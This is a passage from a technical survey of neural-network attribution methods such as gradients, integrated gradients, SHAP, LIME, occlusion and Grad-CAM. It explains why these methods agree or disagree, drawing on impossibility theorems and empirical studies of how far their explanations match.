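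The methods agree only if they explain the logit, because a class probability also depends on the logits of the other classes and is a nonlinear function of them. The replacement value matters less than it does for pixels. Filling every removed position with the same activations ck instead of zeros shifts all scores by the same amount, (1/Z) × sum over k of wk × ck. This can change the sign of a position's score but not its rank.

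Methods can therefore disagree on such a network for two reasons. The layers before the last feature map are nonlinear, and the methods often explain different layers. For example, Grad-CAM scores cells in a late feature map, while integrated gradients scores input pixels. Maps for different layers can differ even if every layer is linear, because a filter that only shifts values sideways also shifts the map. Explaining the same layer with every method removes this second cause of disagreement, and in experiments by Rao, Böhle and Schiele, the differences did shrink at the last layer.

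### Which saliency methods coincide in a nonlinear network

Between the pixels and the last feature map, a signal passes through many nonlinear units. Ancona and colleagues worked out which saliency methods still coincide there. They showed that the ε-rule and DeepLIFT are ordinary backward passes in which only the slope at each nonlinear unit changes. For a unit with input z and output φ(z), the slopes are:

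| Method | Slope at the unit | Final multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | φ′(z) | xi |
| LRP, ε-rule | φ(z) / z | xi |
| DeepLIFT | [φ(z) − φ(z′)] / (z − z′) | xi − xi′ |

For a ReLU, the first two slopes are equal, so the ε-rule matches gradient × input in ReLU networks. If the network also has no biases and the baseline is zero, every z′ is zero, and DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give the same scores too. Integrated gradients matches because, without biases, multiplying the input by any positive number multiplies every activation by the same number. No unit switches on or off between zero and the input, and the gradient stays constant along the path. In the three-input network, the constant 1 inside the first ReLU breaks this equivalence.

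Perturbation methods can still differ from this group. The function ReLU(x1 − x2) has no bias, and its output at (3, 1) is 2:

| Method, zero baseline | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| The four saliency methods | 3 | −1 |
| Occlusion | 2 | −1 |
| Shapley values | 2.5 | −0.5 |

Ancona and colleagues point out that occlusion also multiplies the input by an average gradient, but averages it over a different path. In occlusion, the path raises x1 from 0 to 3 while x2 stays at 1. The slope is 0 for the first third of this path and 1 for the rest, so x1 scores 3 × 2/3 = 2. Integrated gradients raises both inputs together, and the slope for x1 is 1 throughout, so x1 scores 3.

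The ε-rule can fail with other activation functions. A sigmoid unit outputs about 0.5 for an input near zero, so φ(z)/z is about 50 at z = 0.01, although the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. In tests by Ancona and colleagues, such large values concentrated the attribution on a few features.

They also compared two models that classified film reviews as positive or negative, both 87.3 per cent accurate. In a shallow network, which behaved almost linearly, occlusion and the four saliency methods gave practically the same scores. In an LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates multiply signals, DeepLIFT diverged from integrated gradients. Whether methods agree can thus depend on the model's internal structure, even when the data and accuracy are the same.

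### Methods as fits to a neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a more general account of why methods differ. They show that eight methods all approximate the network f near an input x0 with a simple function g, in these cases a linear one:

g* = the function g in G that minimizes the average of loss(f, g) over perturbed inputs from a neighbourhood of x0.

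G is the set of allowed simple functions. The methods differ in their neighbourhoods and in whether the loss compares outputs or slopes.

| Method | Perturbed inputs | The loss compares |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Input plus vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus Gaussian noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a LIME variant for continuous data | Input plus Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients | Input times a random number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
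| Gradient × input | Input times a number just below 1 | Slopes |
| Occlusion | Input with one feature removed | Changes in output |
| LIME | Input with random sets removed, mostly small ones | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Input with random sets removed, Shapley weights | Outputs |

SmoothGrad, for example, computes the mean of the network's slopes for each input. A linear function has one fixed slope per input, and these means are the fixed slopes with the smallest average squared distance from the network's slopes.

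The account's groups differ from the three families. Han and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict life expectancy from World Health Organization data and explained its output for 100 test cases. Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave similar scores to occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP, while the gradient and SmoothGrad formed a separate group. This fits the linear case, where methods in the first group return the weight times the input and those in the second return the weight alone.

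The account does not cover Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT or LRP. DeepLIFT and LRP fall outside it because their scores can depend on more than the function a network computes, as seen in networks A and B. Han and colleagues exclude Grad-CAM because they consider its attributions independent of the model. This claim is too broad, because in networks with average pooling, Grad-CAM before clipping equals gradient × activation and so describes the step from the last feature map to the logit.

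### What the no-free-lunch theorem advises

Han and colleagues also prove that no explanation fits well everywhere unless the model is simple. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error that any function in G can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another on which its largest error is at least d(f, G). The proof uses a neighbourhood that stretches from x0 to the input where the explanation is most wrong.

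For example, let f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) for x between 0 and 2. The best straight line, 0.5x − 0.25, never differs from f by more than 0.25. At x = 0.5 the gradient is zero, so the gradient explanation is a flat line at zero. This line matches f exactly up to x = 1 but is off by 1 at x = 2.

The theorem rules out a method that is best for all purposes. It does not show that every explanation fails in practice, because the second neighbourhood may consist of inputs that nobody cares about. Han and colleagues therefore advise users to decide first for which changes to the input the explanation should predict the model's output, and then choose the method that fits those changes.

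The choice of perturbation also affects which methods do best in tests. Han and colleagues perturbed the features that each method ranked as least important, counting a smaller change in the output as a better result. The group that includes occlusion and integrated gradients did best when they replaced these features with zeros, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added Gaussian noise.

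Han and colleagues propose choosing a method that returns the model's own weights when the model is linear. On continuous data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME meet this criterion. Integrated gradients and gradient × input would meet it without their final multiplication by the input. For binary inputs, Han and colleagues recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. They consider none of the eight methods suitable for inputs with several discrete values.

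Removal can be misleading on continuous data. The function sin(πx) is zero at both x = 0 and x = 1, so replacing 1 with 0 does not change the output, although the slope at 1 is −π. But applied as a general rule, the criterion favors local attributions, which would mislead the investor who wants to know where the final capital came from.

### The impossibility theorem, premise by premise

Bilodeau and colleagues prove from four premises that a large class of methods cannot reliably answer the common question of what happens to the output if a single feature changes a little. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a higher credit score would help, or a radiologist might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

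- **The method is complete.** Its scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline inputs. With a single baseline input, this is the completeness property of integrated gradients.
- **The method is linear.** If the model is a sum of curves that each depend on one feature, a feature's score depends only on its own curve. The model itself need not be linear.
- **The baseline lies at least partly outside the range in question.** The feature must also be able to take values throughout that range and somewhat beyond it. A black image usually satisfies the condition on the baseline.
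- **The models can be complex enough.** They must be able to combine any behaviour inside the range with straight lines outside it, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do.

Integrated gradients and SHAP are complete and linear, although integrated gradients is complete only under mild smoothness conditions. The result for SHAP covers the version that fills in missing features without regard to the ones still present. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem for the version that takes the present features into account, but leave the proof to future work. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME are not complete.

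Four functions of one feature show how the proof works. The feature's value is 1, its baseline is 0, and the user asks about the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Each function is a straight line between 0 and 0.8.

| Function | From 0.8 to 1.2 | f(1) | f(0) | Integrated gradients and SHAP | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x − 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1.5 − x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
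| D | 1.5 − x | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2 | −1 |

With a single feature, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), whatever the function does near 1. A, B and C all score zero, although raising the feature increases A, decreases B and leaves C unchanged. D has a positive score, but raising the feature lowers D's output.

Someone who sees only the score cannot tell A from B. If p is the probability that they advise raising the feature, they are right with probability p for A and 1 − p for B, so in the worst case they do no better than a coin toss. The argument extends to many features because, by linearity, adding curves for other features does not change this feature's score. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a pair of models exists for any two behaviours inside the range and for any score.

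Occlusion does not satisfy completeness, so the theorem does not formally apply to it. But occlusion also scores these functions as f(1) − f(0), and the same construction makes it fail whenever the replacement value lies outside the range. The limitation therefore affects both perturbation and saliency methods.

### How much the theorem matters in practice

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce models like A and B, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case. They proved that, for a family of simple curves with a random coefficient, the score's sign differs from the slope's sign in 25 to 50 per cent of cases.

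They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, moved one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and tried to predict the effect from the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in nearly all the tests. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular data, but on images all the methods were close to guessing. The image tests used single pixels, ten at a time, so they provide little evidence about whether a map identifies the right region.

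Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which the researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure. This inference is risky because a criterion can raise the measure when combined with some criteria and lower it when combined with others, and these effects can cancel out. The theorem does not directly cover this case, though, because it requires features with more than a few possible values, and a trial either applies a criterion or does not.

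The scores can still be valid measures of contribution. The difference between global and local attributions matters in practice because, as the theorem shows, comparing an input with a distant baseline does not reveal how the model behaves near that input.

Bilodeau and colleagues leave users three ways to determine how a model's output changes. If the model is linear, or known to be simple enough, the attribution can be sufficient. If the change to the input is small enough, the gradient is sufficient. Otherwise, the user can run the model on many altered inputs within the range. For a watermark of ten pixels, and assuming a limit on how steeply the output can change, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1 per cent change in output from a 5 per cent change in the pixels with over 90 per cent probability and no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the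 number of pixels, and at the rate implied here, 20 pixels would take roughly 200 million.

### Later results in 2025 and 2026

Later papers extend these limits. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that an explanation of a single output reveals nothing definite about a model unless the user can assume that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. This also limits the second way out, because a gradient does not indicate the size of the region where it holds. The paper suggests supplying more information than a single explanation and questions whether current methods suit the European Union's AI Act. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves a similar result for counterfactual explanations, which present an altered input that would have received a different decision.

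*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The paper's "complete" may not mean the same as Bilodeau's. One reason for the result is that equally good models can rely on either of two interchangeable features, so retraining can reverse the ranking. Comparing methods on the same trained model avoids this disagreement between models.

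Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that criteria for faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They also object that earlier attempts to unify the methods give no justification for preferring one criterion over another for a particular use. One of their examples is the notice a US lender must send to a rejected applicant, stating the principal reasons for the decision. They examined a bank's proposal to choose these reasons using a form of Shapley value, and found that the purpose of the notice justified some of the proposal's choices but did not settle others. If applicants also want to know what to change, Bilodeau's theorem applies, and the lender would do better to run the model on changes the applicants could make.

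## How often the methods agree on the same prediction

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at three US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always run several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they often get conflicting explanations. The researchers recruited the interviewees through the companies' explainable machine learning groups and mailing lists, so the figures describe specialists.

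All but one of the interviewees thought raw scores from different methods could not be compared directly, because a LIME weight and a Shapley value are different quantities. They saw a conflict when two methods had different top features, ranked them in a different order or gave them opposite signs. One interviewee described two explanations of a refused loan that differed on whether a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

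### Measuring agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. Suppose two methods give four features the following scores:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Method 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Ranked by size, ignoring signs, the top three features are (a, b, c) for method 1 and (a, c, d) for method 2.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
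|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that appear in both lists | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that match in both position and sign | 1/3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 4/6 |
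| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient, from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings) | 0.4 |

Pairwise rank agreement and rank correlation cover whatever features the user selects, here all four. Some studies use another rank correlation, Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, it follows from the pairwise rank agreement P:

τ = 2P − 1.

In the example, τ is 1/3.

Two random rankings of n features also agree to some extent. On average, their feature agreement is k/n, their rank agreement is 1/n and their pairwise rank agreement is 1/2, while both correlations are zero. A rank agreement of 0.1 is therefore below chance for seven features but well above chance for 44.

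### Results on tabular data

Krishna and colleagues compared two perturbation methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, with four saliency methods: the gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. They did not include an activation method.

| Data | Models | Parts that receive scores |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: 4,937 criminal defendants | Logistic regression, neural network, random forest, boosted trees | 7 features |
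| German Credit: 1,000 loan applicants | The same four types | 20 features |
| AG News: 127,600 sentences from news articles | LSTM | Words |
| 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC | ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet | Image segments or pixels |

COMPAS is a commercial tool that rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and the models predict whether its rating is high or low. For methods that use samples or steps, the experimenters increased the number until the explanations stopped changing much, or set it well above the usual recommendation. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

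For the COMPAS neural network, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad on average, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs agreed much less. Han and colleagues' account predicts this split between methods that return a slope and methods that multiply it by the input. Agreement also varied widely between defendants, and 14 of the 15 possible pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants.

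Krishna and colleagues call a disagreement non-trivial if a measure of agreement falls below 0.75, or below 0.5 for rank correlation. The 0.75 threshold works poorly for feature agreement on COMPAS, where they compared the top five of only seven features. Any two top-five lists share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and random rankings would average 0.71. So the comparatively high feature agreement on this dataset is weak evidence that the methods give high importance to the same features.

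The methods often agreed less on German Credit. Some of the drop in rank agreement comes from the measure itself, because the agreement expected by chance falls from 0.14 with seven features to 0.05 with 20. In further tests on tables with up to 128 features, disagreement did not grow drastically, although LIME and KernelSHAP had much lower rank correlations with the other methods on the largest table.

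The methods disagreed about as much on neural networks as on logistic regression, or more. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to explain, so each method makes different errors. But the methods also measure different quantities, and the correct values of those quantities differ more in a nonlinear model, which could also explain the results.

### Segments and pixels

On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank agreement of 0.85. The saliency methods all disagreed strongly with one another. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, for example, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

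LIME and KernelSHAP scored image segments, while the saliency methods scored pixels, so the results do not show that perturbation methods are more consistent. Krishna and colleagues could have compared all six methods on the same segments by adding up the saliency scores within each one, but they did not.

The segments make agreement easier because they come from PASCAL's hand-drawn outlines of whole objects, so a typical photograph has only a few. If there are two segments, LIME with equal sample weights and no penalty returns exactly the Shapley values, because both methods then average a segment's effect with the other segment present and with it absent.

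Pixels have the opposite problem, because noise can hide an agreement that exists at a larger scale. Suppose two maps share a signal that is constant within each segment and has a variance of 1 across segments. Each map adds its own independent noise, with a variance of 100, to every pixel. The correlation between the maps is then

1 / (1 + 100) = 0.01.

Averaging over segments of 10,000 pixels reduces the noise variance to 0.01, and the correlation becomes

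1 / (1 + 0.01) = 0.99.

Real noise is not independent from pixel to pixel, so the gain would be smaller. Still, two maps can highlight the same object even when their pixel correlation is near zero.

The unit being scored probably accounts for much of the gap. Two pairs of methods, the gradient with SmoothGrad and gradient × input with integrated gradients, agreed on COMPAS but not on pixels. Since the methods were the same, the difference must come from the unit, the data or the much deeper network. The unit can't explain the whole gap, because integrated gradients and SmoothGrad disagreed even on COMPAS, where both scored the same seven features.

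Methods can also disagree when both produce coarse maps. *Grad-CAM* compares its own heatmaps with occlusion maps and reports an average rank correlation of only 0.254 over 2,510 images. At that correlation, one method's ranking accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in the other's. The correlation would probably change with the size of the occluding patch, since patch size changes the occlusion map.

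### Agreement on text

For the LSTM that sorted news sentences by topic, Krishna and colleagues compared each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement was low, below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, though chance would give only about 0.02. The gradient and gradient × input had a feature agreement of 0.61, compared with 0.25 expected by chance.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, compared a recurrent network that reads text in both directions (a BiLSTM) with a small transformer, DistilBERT. They explained 500 inputs from each of five datasets. Besides LIME, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, they used SHAP versions of the last two, called Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. They also treated attention weights as an explanation, which is close to an activation method because the network computes these weights internally. The table shows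 Kendall's τ for a dataset of film review sentences:

| Methods | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients and LIME | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| DeepLIFT and LIME | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients and attention | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 | 0.04 |

Across all five datasets, agreement between the methods other than attention averaged 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT, excluding comparisons between a method and its own SHAP version. DeepLIFT's poor handling of multiplied signals can't fully explain the difference, because the gates in a BiLSTM also multiply signals.

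Attention agreed weakly with the other methods in both models, averaging 0.18 and 0.17. For the BiLSTM, this may be due more to the tasks than to the explanations. When Neely and colleagues trained it with equal attention weights for every token, its accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on all five datasets. The tasks therefore hardly require attention, although a network trained with attention may still use it.

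Agreement was also lower when the input was a pair of texts, for example when the model had to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. If two words together create a contradiction, there may be no right answer to which matters more, as with x1 and x2 in the three-input network.

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) argue in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* that rank correlation understates agreement. In their example, two methods both give the word "great" the highest score in a seven-word sentence, 1.00 and 0.80. The other six words score between 0.01 and 0.06, and the two methods rank them in opposite orders. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) is −0.43, while Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is 0.99. This is a good reason not to let trivial words decide the result, but Pearson's correlation has the opposite problem, because the word "great" determines almost all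 of it here.

On real data, Pearson's correlation was consistently higher than Kendall's τ. For DistilBERT, the averages over four datasets ranged from 0.28 to 0.36 for Pearson's and from 0.15 to 0.18 for Kendall's. Both sets of averages include two pairs of nearly identical methods, DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP and integrated gradients with Grad-SHAP. For the BiLSTM, DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP had a correlation of 1.00, so including that pair raises the average without adding information.

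### Agreement on summaries

Explaining a text generator also requires a way to explain a whole passage of output. Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, studied two news-summarizing transformers, BART on BBC articles and PEGASUS on CNN and Daily Mail articles. For 500 articles from each source, they computed token scores with attention, DeepLIFT, LIME and Gradient SHAP (also called Grad-SHAP), then combined them into one score per sentence.

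For BART, the rank correlation was 0.64 between attention and DeepLIFT but only 0.10 between attention and LIME. For PEGASUS, the highest correlation was 0.44, between attention and Gradient SHAP. LIME agreed least with the other methods in both models.

Because pairwise rank agreement can be converted into Kendall's τ, results from these studies can share a scale:

| Methods and model | Unit | Pairs in the same order | τ |
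|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and KernelSHAP, ResNet-18 | Image segment | 93% | 0.86 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT, BART | Sentence | 75% | 0.50 |
| Average without attention, BiLSTM | Token | 71% | 0.43 |
| Attention and Gradient SHAP, PEGASUS | Sentence | 66% | 0.32 |
| Average without attention, DistilBERT | Token | 55% | 0.11 |
| Attention and LIME, BART | Sentence | 54% | 0.08 |

The comparison is rough because the models and data differ. It suggests that larger units can increase agreement, but that the choice of methods matters at least as much, since sentence-level agreement for BART ranges from fair to almost none depending on the methods compared.

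Aswani and Shetty also tried to reduce disagreement by grouping each article's sentences by meaning and explaining the summary of each group separately. With PEGASUS, feature agreement between attention and Gradient SHAP for the top four sentences rose from 0.33 to 0.67. Much of this increase could come from having fewer sentences to choose from, since two random selections of four sentences have an average feature agreement of 0.2 when drawn from 20 sentences and 0.5 when drawn from eight. Rank correlation, which isn't inflated by shorter lists in this way, did not improve, and for attention and DeepLIFT on BART it fell from 0.64 to 0.43. The procedure also changes what is being explained, because the model now summarizes a group of sentences instead of the whole article.

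### How practitioners choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network to 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry. Twelve of them had taken part in the interviews. In 68 per cent of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This figure doesn't estimate how often methods conflict, because the researchers selected the examples. The paper is inconsistent about whether they selected for strong disagreement or for high rank correlation.

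When participants saw a disagreement, they answered "it depends" in 38 per cent of cases. Otherwise they clearly favoured some methods, choosing KernelSHAP in 67 per cent of the conflicts that involved it and gradient × input in 7 per cent. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was, and nearly a third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. In another 23 per cent, participants said in effect that LIME and SHAP are the right methods for tabular data.

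People who choose between explanations by intuition tend to favour plausible ones over faithful ones. One participant noticed that gradient × input marked only age and race as important and thought this might point to biased data. If the network did rely on age and race, anyone who preferred a more sensible-looking explanation would miss that reliance, which is the most important thing to find in an audit.

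Fourteen participants said they meet such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them follow personal rules, such as using a favourite method, and five had no clear way to decide. The other two proposed a measurement, such as a test of faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86 per cent of respondents use ad hoc rules or are unsure, is therefore based on 12 of these 14 people.

### Does agreement show that an explanation is correct?

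Trusting what several methods agree on may seem more objective than choosing one, and researchers have used the same reasoning to evaluate methods. As Neely and colleagues recount, Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that attention weights are not an explanation, partly because the weights correlated weakly with gradient × input and with the effects of removing single words. Later papers cited higher correlations with established methods as evidence that their own versions of attention were more faithful.

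Agreement between methods makes their answer more likely to be right if they address the same question and make independent errors. Suppose two methods each try to identify the most important of ten features. Each is right 60 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the nine wrong features at random. If their errors are independent, both are right in 36 per cent of cases, and both pick the same wrong feature in 0.4 × 0.4 / 9, or 1.8 per cent. When they agree, they are right 95 per cent of the time. But if the same inputs mislead both methods in the same way, they always agree and are right only 60 per cent of the time.

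Attribution methods often make the same errors. In the three-input network at (1, 1, 1), occlusion and four of the saliency methods all give x1 and x2 a score of zero because the output is flat there, even though x1 and x2 played a part in it.

Whether most methods agree can also depend on which methods the experimenters included. Aswani and Shetty treat the agreement between attention and DeepLIFT as a sign of some reliability, and call LIME the outlier. But LIME was the only perturbation method among the four, so it might disagree with the others because it measures something different.

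Disagreement is equally hard to interpret, because two methods can differ and both be faithful. In the three-input network, several different attributions correctly describe the same output. Jukić and colleagues assume instead that a trained model has only one correct importance ranking for each decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. That inference is valid only if the methods estimate the same quantity. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, for example, are both meant to approximate Shapley values, but their τ on DistilBERT was 0.04 for film reviews, so at least one of them must have been a poor approximation there.

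Low agreement isn't a reliable warning about the prediction either. Jukić and colleagues divided inputs into easy ones, which the model classified correctly after every round of training, ambiguous ones, which it got right about half the time, and hard ones, which it always got wrong. They expected the most agreement on easy inputs but found the most on ambiguous ones. On film review sentences, the average Pearson correlation was 0.24 for easy inputs, 0.36 for ambiguous ones and 0.30 for hard ones. The researchers suggest that an easy text contains so much evidence for its class that small changes hardly affect the output, leaving gradient-based methods little to measure.

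Neely and colleagues conclude that, without a known correct ranking, rank correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar. Jukić and colleagues accept that agreement is far from an ideal test but still consider it useful alongside others. The two positions are fairly close. Agreement between methods with different weaknesses is some evidence that a ranking is correct, but judging how strong that evidence is requires knowing the weaknesses, which a correlation coefficient doesn't show.

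### Training models so that explanations agree

Developers can raise agreement by changing the model. Jukić and colleagues added a training penalty that keeps each token's internal representation close to the vector for its word. In recurrent networks, these representations often become so similar that they describe the whole text instead of individual tokens. On film review sentences, the penalty raised the average Pearson correlation between methods from 0.28 to 0.60 for DistilBERT and from 0.65 to 0.86 for the BiLSTM. The models remained about as accurate, partly because the researchers chose the strongest penalty that lowered a standard accuracy measure by no more than three points.

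Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained networks for agreement directly. Their training objective has the form

(1 − λ) × classification error + λ × disagreement between the gradient and integrated gradients.

They measure disagreement with a mixture of Spearman's and Pearson's correlations, because each can miss a kind of agreement that matters to users. In one example, two explanations rank the features identically by size but have a Pearson correlation of −0.83.

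They tested the objective on three tabular datasets, using small networks and mostly λ = 0.5. On housing data, pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and integrated gradients rose from 87 to 96 per cent on new examples. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not part of the objective, rose from 56 to 79 per cent. On electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. All the networks remained more accurate than a linear model, which a developer could otherwise use instead.

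Schwarzschild and colleagues expected this training to make the networks more linear, because the gradient at a point equals the average gradient along a path if the slope is constant. They fitted linear functions to slices of the networks' outputs and found that the fit improved as λ increased. But weight decay also improved the fit and hardly affected agreement. Their reasoning also leaves out the last step of integrated gradients, multiplying by the input, which can make the two methods rank features differently even in a linear model.

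Higher agreement in these experiments shows that developers can build models for which the choice of method matters less. This is useful if the explanations still contain information about the model. Because the methods stay the same, higher agreement doesn't show which explanation of the original model was right.

To check whether training for agreement had made the explanations arbitrary, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features to the data. A good explanation should give these little weight. On the electricity data, LIME put at least one of them among its top five features in 11.8 per cent of cases after ordinary training and in 9.1 per cent after training for agreement. For SmoothGrad on bank marketing data, the share fell from 43.1 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The explanations had therefore not become arbitrary. But the test only detects weight given to useless features,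 so two methods that both overlooked an important feature would still pass it.

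## Comparing the families at the same layer

Grad-CAM heatmaps usually look tidier than gradient maps and often do better in tests of whether a map marks the right object. But Grad-CAM normally explains only the last part of a network, while gradient and occlusion maps explain all of it, so a difference between their maps can come from the method or the layer.

In 2022, Rao and colleagues separated these two causes by running eleven methods from all three families at the same layers of the same image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet-18. Rao, Böhle and Schiele added LRP and five more convolutional networks in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023).

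### Splitting the network in two

Any layer divides a network into two functions, one applied after the other:

f(x) = g(h(x)).

Here h contains the layers up to the chosen one, and g contains the rest. Rao and colleagues treat h as fixed preprocessing and use every method to explain g, with the activations h(x) as its input. At the last convolutional layer, gradient × input multiplies each activation by its gradient, occlusion slides its square across the feature maps, and RISE masks them. Grad-CAM can also be applied at the pixels, where it treats the colour channels as feature maps.

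The main comparison uses the image itself, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. Maps from deeper layers have fewer positions, so the experimenters enlarged them to the size of the image before scoring.

### Four photographs in one image

To score the maps, Rao and colleagues used a test that Böhle, Fritz and Schiele had introduced in 2021. They put four photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid, gave the whole grid to the network and explained the logit of one class at a time. The localization score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the cell with that class:

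L = positive attribution in the right cell / positive attribution in the whole grid.

Suppose a map explains "greyhound", and its positive attributions add up to 6 in the greyhound's cell and to 1, 2 and 1 in the other three. The score is 6/10 = 0.6. Negative attributions do not count, so the score would still be 0.6 if the greyhound's cell also contained attributions of −5. A perfect map scores 1, and a map with the same positive value everywhere scores 0.25.

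The experimenters chose only photographs that the network classified with a confidence of at least 0.99, so each cell should contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the other three. They made 500 grids and explained all four classes in each, which gave 2,000 attributions per method.

This assumption can fail when two classes look alike. In one grid, two cells contained dogs of different breeds, and occlusion marked both dogs when used to explain the logit for the breed in the top left cell. The score counts the attribution on the second dog as a mistake. But the second dog's features affected that logit, so the map may have been faithful.

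### Cutting off the other cells

Rao and colleagues therefore built a version of the test in which some attributions are certainly wrong. They passed the four photographs through the convolutional layers separately and gave each cell its own copy of the final classifier. The output for the top left cell then has no connection to the other cells. Blanking out the other photographs would give a weaker guarantee, because the shape and position of a blank patch can still influence a network.

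In these disconnected grids, the top left and bottom right photographs show the same class. A method that marks everything typical of a class, whether or not the output depends on it, will mark both. Results were similar in a partly disconnected version, where each cell has its own classifier but the convolutional layers can still carry some information across the borders.

### What each family scored

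The table summarizes the results. The entries for the ordinary grid compare explanations of the whole network with explanations of its last part.

| Method | Ordinary grid, pixels | Ordinary grid, last layer | Disconnected grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | Near chance | At chance or slightly above | Nearly perfect |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Near chance | Close to Grad-CAM | Nearly perfect |
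| LRP, mainly with the z⁺-rule | Good | Good | Nearly perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Poor | Good | Credits the repeated class |
| Layer-CAM | Weak and noisy | Uneven | Nearly perfect |
| Occlusion | Good on about half the grids | Good | Nearly perfect, slightly lower in later layers |
| RISE | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

At the input pixels, most saliency methods placed positive scores outside the correct cell almost as often as inside it. At the last layer, gradient × input and integrated gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM lost its advantage when applied to the whole network, because at the pixels it marked edges in all four cells.

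Rao and colleagues repeated the comparison at every depth of seven networks (VGG11, VGG19, ResNet-18, ResNet-152, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet). Integrated gradients and gradient × input improved steadily towards the last layer, Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM were poor except near the end, and LRP did well throughout. The common impression that gradient methods are noisy and Grad-CAM is clear therefore comes largely from comparing them at different layers.

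For five of the seven networks, however, the match at the last layer follows from the algebra of average pooling. Gradient × input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline and Grad-CAM must all give the same map there, apart from a constant factor and the clipping of negative values, which don't affect the localization score. The plain gradient stays at chance because it is equal at every position. The methods could have differed only on the two VGG networks, which have several fully connected layers after the feature maps, but they gave similar results there too.

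### Credit for a photograph that had no influence

At the last layer, every CAM method in the comparison except Layer-CAM did worse on the disconnected grids than on the ordinary grids. These methods give each feature map a single weight, so they credit both photographs of the repeated class. If the two activate the same feature maps equally strongly and nothing else is active, half of the attribution goes to the photograph that had no influence, and the localization score is 0.5. Layer-CAM avoids this by weighting each position separately.

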